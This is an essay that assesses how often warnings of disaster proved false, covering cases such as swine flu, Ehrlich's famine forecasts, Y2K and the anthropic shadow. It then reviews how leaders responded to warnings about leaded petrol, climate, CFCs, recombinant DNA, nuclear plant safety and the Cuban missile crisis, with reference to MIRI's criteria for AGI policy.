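Acid rain is typical of the real risks. Two of the critics' books said it posed little or no threat to American forests, but in 1996 a federal research programme reported that it had harmed spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. Nitrites are a harder case, because they can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism. American regulators continued to allow them but required lower doses, which seems a sensible way to manage two real dangers.

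The four false alarms have little in common. One was over a flu epidemic that never came. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. About 40 million had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

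The American government also required warning labels on saccharin in 1977, because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism does not seem to apply to humans. Regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria, after studies in the 1960s found harm in animals fed irradiated food. Later reviews found the food safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest again. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

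Hansen and Tickner argue that even in hindsight the swine flu decision was not obviously wrong, and a rough calculation supports this. Congress provided $135 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented a loss of that size and had no side effects, it would have been worth buying at any chance of a pandemic above 3.5 percent. A false alarm therefore doesn't show that a forecast was badly calibrated. People who correctly give each of ten dangers a 10 percent chance should expect about nine false alarms, which critics can then count against them.

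### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner asked whether precaution leads to needless rules, which is a narrower question than whether pessimists are often wrong. The difference matters most for the eleven alarms that led to no regulation, because a warning can be false without leading to a needless rule. In 1998, a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Large studies found no association, and in 2004, 10 of the 12 original authors who could be reached withdrew their support for the interpretation.

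Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so the case is not counted as a false alarm. But many British parents refused it for their children, which is the kind of harm that critics of pessimism have in mind.

The demand for high confidence also reduces the number of confirmed false alarms, because safety is hard to prove. At that time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Some of the 32 unresolved cases are therefore likely to be false alarms that nobody had yet been able to confirm. Mobile phones may be one of them, since a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that they probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer.

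In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the reviewers classed many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating an ambiguous statistical association as a known cause, and that this could explain why they found so few false alarms. His argument has some support, since the list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American food regulators generally recognise as safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

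The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the cases are sorted. As a rough lower bound, the four confirmed false alarms are 5 percent of the 88 cases. If every unresolved case and every unregulated alarm also turned out to be false, the share would be 47 out of 88, or 53 percent. Neither figure is an error rate for warnings in general, because the list includes only warnings that somebody had called false. It would leave out a warning that everyone now accepts, such as the one about smoking and lung cancer.

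The review does support the more modest conclusion that catalogues of false alarms are unreliable. Even if Cox is right about half of the 28 real risks, the critics' lists of false alarms still include asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, and the destruction of the ozone layer.

### A rate of error

Estimating the rate of false alarms requires collecting warnings before knowing how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled by 1977, and reassessed them with a generation's more knowledge. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were not.

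Mazur is more willing than Hansen and Tickner to call a warning false. In 1959, for example, Americans became afraid of cranberries that growers had treated with a supposedly carcinogenic weedkiller. Mazur counts this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner say it is still unresolved.

He also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Rachel Carson, who warned the public about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and a citizen, was an exception. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest, so an alarming tone is poor evidence that a warning is false.

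Whether 42 percent is too many depends on how much harm false alarms do compared with missed dangers. People put up with smoke detectors that go off when they make toast because a false alarm wastes a minute and a fire might kill them. Some false alarms do much more harm. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* argues that fear of radiation led to an energy policy that favoured coal, whose smoke has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Hansen and Tickner reply that the American nuclear industry declined mainly for economic reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner accept that public opposition played some part, so the fear probably led to some deaths, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate how many.

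Histories of technology contain many older scares. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Coda Story traces the fear of mobile phones partly to 1993, when David Reynard told a television audience that a phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Few of these scares were about mass death. Like Andreessen's list of moral panics, these examples also leave out warnings that proved correct, such as the early ones about leaded petrol, because nobody calls those panics.

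### Famine and the price of metals

Optimists' usual example of a failed forecast of mass death comes from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026. He wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He also said the world's population might fall to about 1.5 billion by 1985, according to The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*. The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) quotes a 1971 speech in which he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

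These forecasts had dates and numbers, so anyone can check them. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that the world's population rose from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while the yearly death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8. It also reports that the share of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024.

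Paul Ehrlich's prediction of famine deaths was wrong even if it spurred people to grow more food, because he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Many people did work hard to prevent famine, but plant breeders had begun the work that raised harvests well before his book came out. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his predictions overstated but plausible at the time.

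Fear of overpopulation also did harm. It encouraged governments and international organisations to push birth control, and the Los Angeles Times column quotes the journalist Charles Mann as saying that this led to millions of sterilisations, often coerced, in countries such as Mexico, Bangladesh and Indonesia. Ehrlich was only one of several influences on these programmes, but he argued openly for compulsion if voluntary methods failed.

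The economist Julian Simon thought that Ehrlich misunderstood scarcity. When a material runs short, its price rises, and Simon expected people to respond by looking for new deposits and substitutes until the price fell again. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with 200 dollars on each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

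Simon was somewhat lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet with prices from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* reports their exact result, which is that Ehrlich wins in 61.2 percent of 98 ten-year periods, with an average return of 10.5 percent. But the periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades, and chance alone might produce six wins in ten. A similar calculation in a book by the historian Paul Sabin gives Ehrlich 63 percent. Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* attributes Ehrlich's advantage largely to the collapse of commodity prices after the First World War, since a bet that starts at the bottom of a slump favours whoever expects prices to rise.

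Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) takes each metal separately, decade by decade, and finds a roughly even split between the two men. It also points out that both men's theories were about the long run, which ten years of prices cannot test. Over more than a century, the prices of the five metals have hardly changed, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. That is much better evidence for Simon than his winning the bet. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* adds that copper, for example, became cheaper in the 1980s because people worked out a new way to extract it.

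Simon kept offering bets, but *Care to Wager Again?* recounts that he turned down one that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1995. They wanted to bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide. Simon objected that these measured the state of the planet, while his claims had only been about human welfare. Each side preferred bets it expected to win. Markets reward people who relieve a metal shortage but mostly don't reward people who protect the atmosphere, so Simon's win on metal prices is weak evidence about dangers that markets don't correct.

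### *The Limits to Growth*

Critics often list *The Limits to Growth* (1972) alongside Ehrlich's book. Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. They built a computer model of how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another worldwide, and ran it under different assumptions. In the "standard run", which continued the trends of the time, industry and population grow past what the planet can support and then collapse during the twenty-first century.

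Reason describes the message of The Limits to Growth as imminent collapse, but the book's standard run showed no collapse before 2000. The impression comes partly from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. Known copper reserves would last 21 years, and five times as much copper would last only 48. The book used the table to illustrate exponential growth, but readers took the 21 years as a forecast. Simon's objection still applies, because the known reserves of a metal grow when a higher price makes people look for more.

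Later researchers compared the model's projections with what happened. In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found that data for 1970 to 2000 were close to the standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, found that the data best fit two other runs. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline.

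The model's runs resemble each other for the first few decades and differ mainly in what comes later. A good fit up to 2020 therefore shows that the model describes growth well, but it is only a weak test of whether the growth will end in collapse.

A much simpler forecast shows how a formula can fit for decades and then fail. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls a paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of the human population over the past two thousand years. In billions, for the year *t*, their formula was roughly

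*N* = 179/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. For 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion people, close to the true figure of about 5.3 billion, so it still looked accurate after thirty years. For November 2025 it gives 179 billion. Birth rates had been falling since the 1960s, which the formula could not account for.

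So *The Limits to Growth* is still unresolved. The collapse it projects is not expected yet, and neither the continued supply of copper nor the good fit to past data shows whether it will happen.

### The year 2000 bug

Telling a false alarm from a self-defeating warning requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had listened. The year 2000 computer bug comes closer than most cases to allowing that comparison. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many machines would read the year as 1900. A program that subtracts a birth year of 65 from 00 gets an age of minus 65. Nobody knew how many power stations, banks and hospitals depended on such programs, and some people expected society to break down.

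The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs to governments and companies at 300 to 600 billion dollars, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about 100 billion. The date change then caused few serious failures, and many people concluded that the warning had been a hoax.

Some failures showed that the Y2K bug was real. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so about 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. US intelligence agencies also lost access to some satellite data for several days. Repairs surely prevented other errors of this kind.

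It is unclear whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. Countries such as Italy and South Korea made far less effort than the United States but got through the date change about as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that many small businesses had also done little and had few problems. He argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

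But the countries that did little about the Y2K bug were not a random sample. Some relied less on old computer systems, and all could use corrected software that others had already paid for. An American bank that repaired its links with foreign banks protected them too. Starting late may also have been enough. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), which looked at about twenty cases of people preparing for a danger well in advance, judged that the bug was easy to deal with even shortly before 2000.

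The Y2K warning was probably exaggerated in part, and in part proved wrong because people acted on it. Without any repairs there would have been many expensive errors, but the experience of countries that started late suggests that a general breakdown was unlikely, and some of the money was probably wasted. If every country had prepared early, even these conclusions would be guesses, because there would be nothing to compare. The same problem affects any warning that the whole world heeds, and it lets people who issue false warnings claim credit for preventing the disaster. That claim is credible only when someone can identify what people did and show how it would have stopped the harm.

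The engineers also had the advantage of being able to set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke. In the AI Impacts survey, people preparing for a danger nearly always had some feedback of this kind. The survey leaves open whether this is good news for work on AI risk or AI is an exception.

### What survivors can see

Every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong. This would be true however dangerous the past had been, because if one had been right, nobody would be alive to review it.

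The same effect hides disasters that would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50 percent chance of suffering such a disaster, which one civilisation in ten survives. Nothing happens on 500 of them. The other 500 are hit, and 50 of those still have historians. Out of 550 planets with historians, then, only 50 have the disaster in their records. A historian who trusted the records would put the chance at 9 percent, when it was really 50. If the true chance is *P* and a civilisation survives with probability *Q*, the share of surviving civilisations that find the disaster in their past is

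*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*),

which shrinks to nothing as *Q* approaches zero. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this the anthropic shadow in 2010.

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival so far is evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Some hold that people should compare only worlds that contain observers, so survival alone is no evidence about the risk. Others hold that survival is still evidence, because it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

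Leslie's view is more convincing, but survival is weak evidence of safety when the record is short. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026. At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been about 8 percent. Eighty-one years without extinction therefore rule out only very high annual risks, and a technology only a few years old has almost no record.

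Survival is better evidence about natural dangers than about new technologies, because humans have lived with natural dangers for some 200,000 years. A yearly extinction risk of even 1 in 1,000 would have made surviving that long practically impossible, so in Leslie's view the natural risk must be far smaller. For new technologies, smaller disasters and near misses are more informative than survival, because they leave witnesses who can report what went wrong and who had been warned.

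## Case histories: what leaders did when they were warned

Companies and governments keep letters, memos and minutes, so historians can often work out what leaders knew about a danger and when. In two well-documented cases, leaded petrol and Exxon's climate research, the people in charge did little for decades. Leaders held back or changed course in three others, including the Cuban missile crisis, in which their own lives were at stake. In each case, it is useful to ask what the leaders knew, what they personally stood to lose, what they did and what made them act. If the self-interest claim is right, those with the most to lose should have been the most careful.

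### Leaded petrol

In 1921 a team under Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol would stop an engine from knocking, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. General Motors, its part-owner DuPont, and Standard Oil of New Jersey later sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology privately warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, before the public heard of any danger (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the risk, Midgley answered that the company had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

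In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week of making the additive, after hallucinations and fits of violence, and more than 30 others fell ill. Midgley told reporters that the men had failed to follow instructions. To show that brief contact was harmless, he poured the liquid over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. He had himself taken time off the year before to recover from lead poisoning, so exposure to a danger evidently does not make everyone careful.

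The main thing the executives stood to lose was money. In 1923 Midgley expected the additive to earn about 36 million dollars a year. Kettering later recalled that the deaths had left the directors "very much afraid". A prosecutor also opened an investigation, which ended without charges. The slow poisoning of the public threatened the executives less. Their own children breathed the fumes too, but they were a few among millions, and nobody could see the harm.

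The companies responded by taking control of the research. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, on terms that let Ethyl comment on and approve the drafts. The bureau also agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" in its internal letters. It reported no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up.

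In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether industry should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Ethyl then suspended sales while a committee of medical experts studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months.

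The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive.

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, produced much of that research. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls him the lead industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with workers in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was naturally present and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that the second group had been breathing the fumes too. Kehoe then found lead in farmers outside Mexico City and took this as proof that he was right.

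The geochemist Clair Patterson had learned to measure traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, so even Kehoe's farmers were contaminated. He soon lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Ethyl's backers had also told the 1925 meeting that nothing else would work. But in 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' conference in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol, and praised the fuel's "tremendous advantages". A government report printed a week before the meeting noted that two dozen other countries routinely used such blends. Alcohol was expensive, and General Motors' researchers thought they could make more money from lead. Decades later, Herbert Needleman, who studied the effect of lead on children's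 intelligence, asked a DuPont employee over dinner why the company had never developed a safer additive. The man said DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so spending 100 million dollars on the research would not pay off.

The industry's position weakened when car makers gained their own reason to oppose lead. To comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970, General Motors decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum that converters use to clean the exhaust. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer lost anything by opposing the additive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead, so it also restricted lead on health grounds, as the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts. Industry fought the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount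 of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37 percent.

The Nation (2000) estimated that 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Most accounts of this missed warning come from critics of the industry, and Needleman was himself a target of its attacks. An honest executive in 1926 could also have pointed to the committee's verdict. The companies' conduct over the next 40 years is much harder to excuse, because they had the money to find out whether the committee's fears were justified and instead paid for studies that could not have settled the question.

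### Exxon's climate projections

In the late 1970s, scientists at Exxon, formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey, began telling their managers that burning oil would warm the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate those forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections of future temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them and taken the rest from outside researchers.

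Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, were accurate. When they adjusted for the difference between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels, 12 were accurate. Several projections came from the same graph. Without that adjustment, counting each graph or table only once gives 10 out of 12, or 83 percent.

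Vague projections pass such a test more easily than precise ones, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent means perfect agreement with observed temperatures and zero means no better than predicting no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent, and those from its own models 72 to 75 percent. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69 percent. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in about 2000, which was roughly right.

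But in public, Exxon's leaders cast doubt on climate science. A 1988 company memo described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty". In 2013 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, called climate models "not competent". Two years later he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although a 1982 Exxon projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

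His predecessor, Lee Raymond, said in 1997 that some of the people warning of global warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. But only about 14 percent of climate papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling, and in 1977 an Exxon scientist had shown the company's top managers a graph that pointed to exceptional warmth.

Two of the three researchers, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits over climate damage and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. This is a reason to be careful about their choice of quotations, but it does not affect the arithmetic. Five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers, so Exxon did not keep all its science secret. A good forecast in a scientist's memo also doesn't prove that the chief executive believed it. He may have preferred not to, which Suleyman would call pessimism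 aversion.

Exxon's leaders were as well informed as anyone, but they had little personal reason to act. Limits on oil would have cost them a great deal, while climate change does most of its harm later and to poorer people. The company also had no equally profitable product to sell instead, and for most of this period no law forced it to look for one.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they aren't flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

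DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. It called the theory unproven but began to look for substitutes. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but further rules looked unlikely after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes.

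In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont supported international limits, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

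The timing suggests that the new evidence mattered, but regulation had already made it much cheaper for DuPont to keep its promise. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue. If DuPont had stopped making them on its own in 1980, its customers could have gone to a competitor. In the race model's terms, the treaty lowered the cost of being careful because its worldwide limit restricted competitors too and created a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply.

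The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the American government supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected the benefits to the United States to far exceed the costs. The EPA put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over many decades. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so Sunstein considers that acting alone was worthwhile for the United States. That would hold even if the EPA had exaggerated the benefits sixtyfold.

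The comparison with climate change supports his argument. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes much of America's coolness towards the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, to the same kind of cost-benefit calculation, which came out very differently. A country does not need to be generous to restrain itself if it gets most of the benefit. But Daniel Magraw, in a reply to Sunstein, objected that governments may also act on considerations other than costs and benefits. Britain's behaviour is hard to explain by national interest. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit CFCs but has actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. British people were also at risk of skin cancer, so perhaps British officials gave more weight to their chemical industry.

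Reagan may have had a more personal reason to support the ozone treaty, since surgeons had removed skin cancers from his nose in 1985 and 1987. Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) summarises Sunstein's view that Reagan ignored ridicule from other conservatives because he saw that preventing cancer would by itself pay for the treaty. If his illness changed his mind, that would support the self-interest claim, but a president who had never been ill would have received the same favourable figures.

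### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford proposed inserting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that a hybrid like this might escape and make people ill, though nobody knew how likely that was.

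*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts what followed. In 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking scientists to suspend such research until they understood the hazards. The suspension became the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, California, and agreed on the conditions for starting again. Laboratories would need physical barriers, and researchers would use organisms that could not easily survive outside. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into funding guidelines.

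The scientists and their assistants would probably have been the first to catch an escaped germ, so they had a personal interest in safety. They also wanted to keep control of their field. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke thinks that preventing outside regulation of the technique was a large motive for the meeting. A scientist also lost little by waiting several months if competitors waited too.

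The agreement was not unanimous. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against the recommendations, as did Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had carried out the first successful cloning experiment and later received the first biotechnology patent.

The feared epidemics never came, and the National Institutes of Health later relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated. The warning may have been a false alarm, but if so, it did little harm, since research resumed within a year.

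Blue and Hogan criticise the meeting for letting the people who made the technology decide which dangers counted. The participants concentrated on laboratory safety, and Berg himself attributed their success to keeping to risks that technical experts could deal with. This limits what self-interest can prevent, because scientists who fear a laboratory infection have less reason to worry about what a buyer might do with the product.

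In 2000 many of the original organisers met again and agreed that the model no longer suited the field, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts. Berg still helped organise a similar meeting in 2015, on editing the genes of human embryos. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, edited human embryos anyway. His case fits the unilateralist's curse, in which one person who disagrees with the rest can go ahead alone.

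### The nuclear operators' inspectors

The owners of American nuclear plants did not get a proper warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to tell its other customers what to do if this happened, but it did not send the instructions. On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

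The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it brought the plant's owner close to bankruptcy, and the clean-up cost about a billion dollars. It also frightened every other utility with a reactor, because people blamed the whole industry. A presidential commission told the operators to set and police their own standards of excellence. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each member's plants, grades them and passes on lessons from accidents and near misses.

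The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The title sums up why the utilities cooperated. An accident at one careless company could close everyone's plants, so each had a selfish reason to care about the others' safety. Most were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival.

Fear of another accident was not enough by itself. INPO shares its grades with the assembled chief executives, so a bad plant embarrasses its boss in front of his peers, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO and can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.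 INPO then sent the company's directors a damning report, and the top executives soon left.

American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much. The system also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

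### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had very strong personal reasons to be careful. Both knew that a nuclear war could kill them, their families and tens of millions of their citizens, and neither could hope to gain anything from it.

People who think deterrence worked can point to how Kennedy and Khrushchev acted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the missile sites and invade. He chose a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to think, and Khrushchev ordered ships carrying weapons to turn back. When a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy decided not to retaliate. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade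 Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both men accepted political damage to avoid a war. In 1963 their governments set up a direct line between the two capitals and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

The argument for luck starts from how little the two leaders knew or controlled. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the plane without Moscow's permission. On the same day another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The crews of American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though historians dispute the details. Kennedy's advisers also did not know that the Soviet troops in Cuba had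 short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

The case of Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, is evidence against the self-interest claim in particular. He urged Khrushchev to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, and he said years later that he had known Cuba would not survive. Fear of death restrains only leaders who put their own survival, or their country's, ahead of everything else.

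The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence that leaders' caution is reliable. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Suppose that peace was 99 percent likely if the leaders' caution was reliable, and 60 percent likely if they were depending on luck. Someone who thought these two explanations equally plausible beforehand should, after seeing peace, raise the probability of the first from 50 percent to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.60), or 62 percent. The details of the crisis are more informative. They suggest that fear made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful once they saw the danger, but did not stop them from getting into it. Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly, and Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba the year before.

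MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises the findings of Jonah Sinick, who thought the crisis reflected badly on elites. In his view, policymakers had made many poor decisions before and during it, and even a 1 percent chance of all-out nuclear war was bad enough to count against them. If such a war would have killed 200 million people, a 1 percent chance of it meant 2 million expected deaths. Sinick called this a guess from a shallow investigation.

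### Two attempts to generalise

Sinick examined the crisis as part of a 2013 project for MIRI, which wanted to know how well policymakers would handle the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as people at most things. He and MIRI listed six ways in which a past case could resemble it:

1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
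2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the cases Sinick examined were poor matches. Climate change fails the fifth test, since most of the harm falls on others. Smallpox had been around for millennia, and many countries had already eliminated it at home before health workers eradicated it by 1979. Solar storms that damage power grids are too small a danger, since the highest cost estimate he found was $1.5 trillion over 50 years. The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match and gave him a small reason for concern. He thought the response to CFCs might have been surprisingly swift, but he had read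 only the first 100 pages of one book about it.

MIRI published these results early to get feedback and said it could not draw confident conclusions from them. The criteria are still useful for judging the cases above. Ethyl's directors and Exxon's executives had little personal incentive to prevent the harm, so their failures are weak evidence about leaders who expect to die in a disaster. The missile crisis meets the fifth and sixth criteria better than any other case, but by 1962 governments had 17 years of experience with nuclear weapons. The scientists at Asilomar were dealing with something new, but the coordination they needed was fairly easy.

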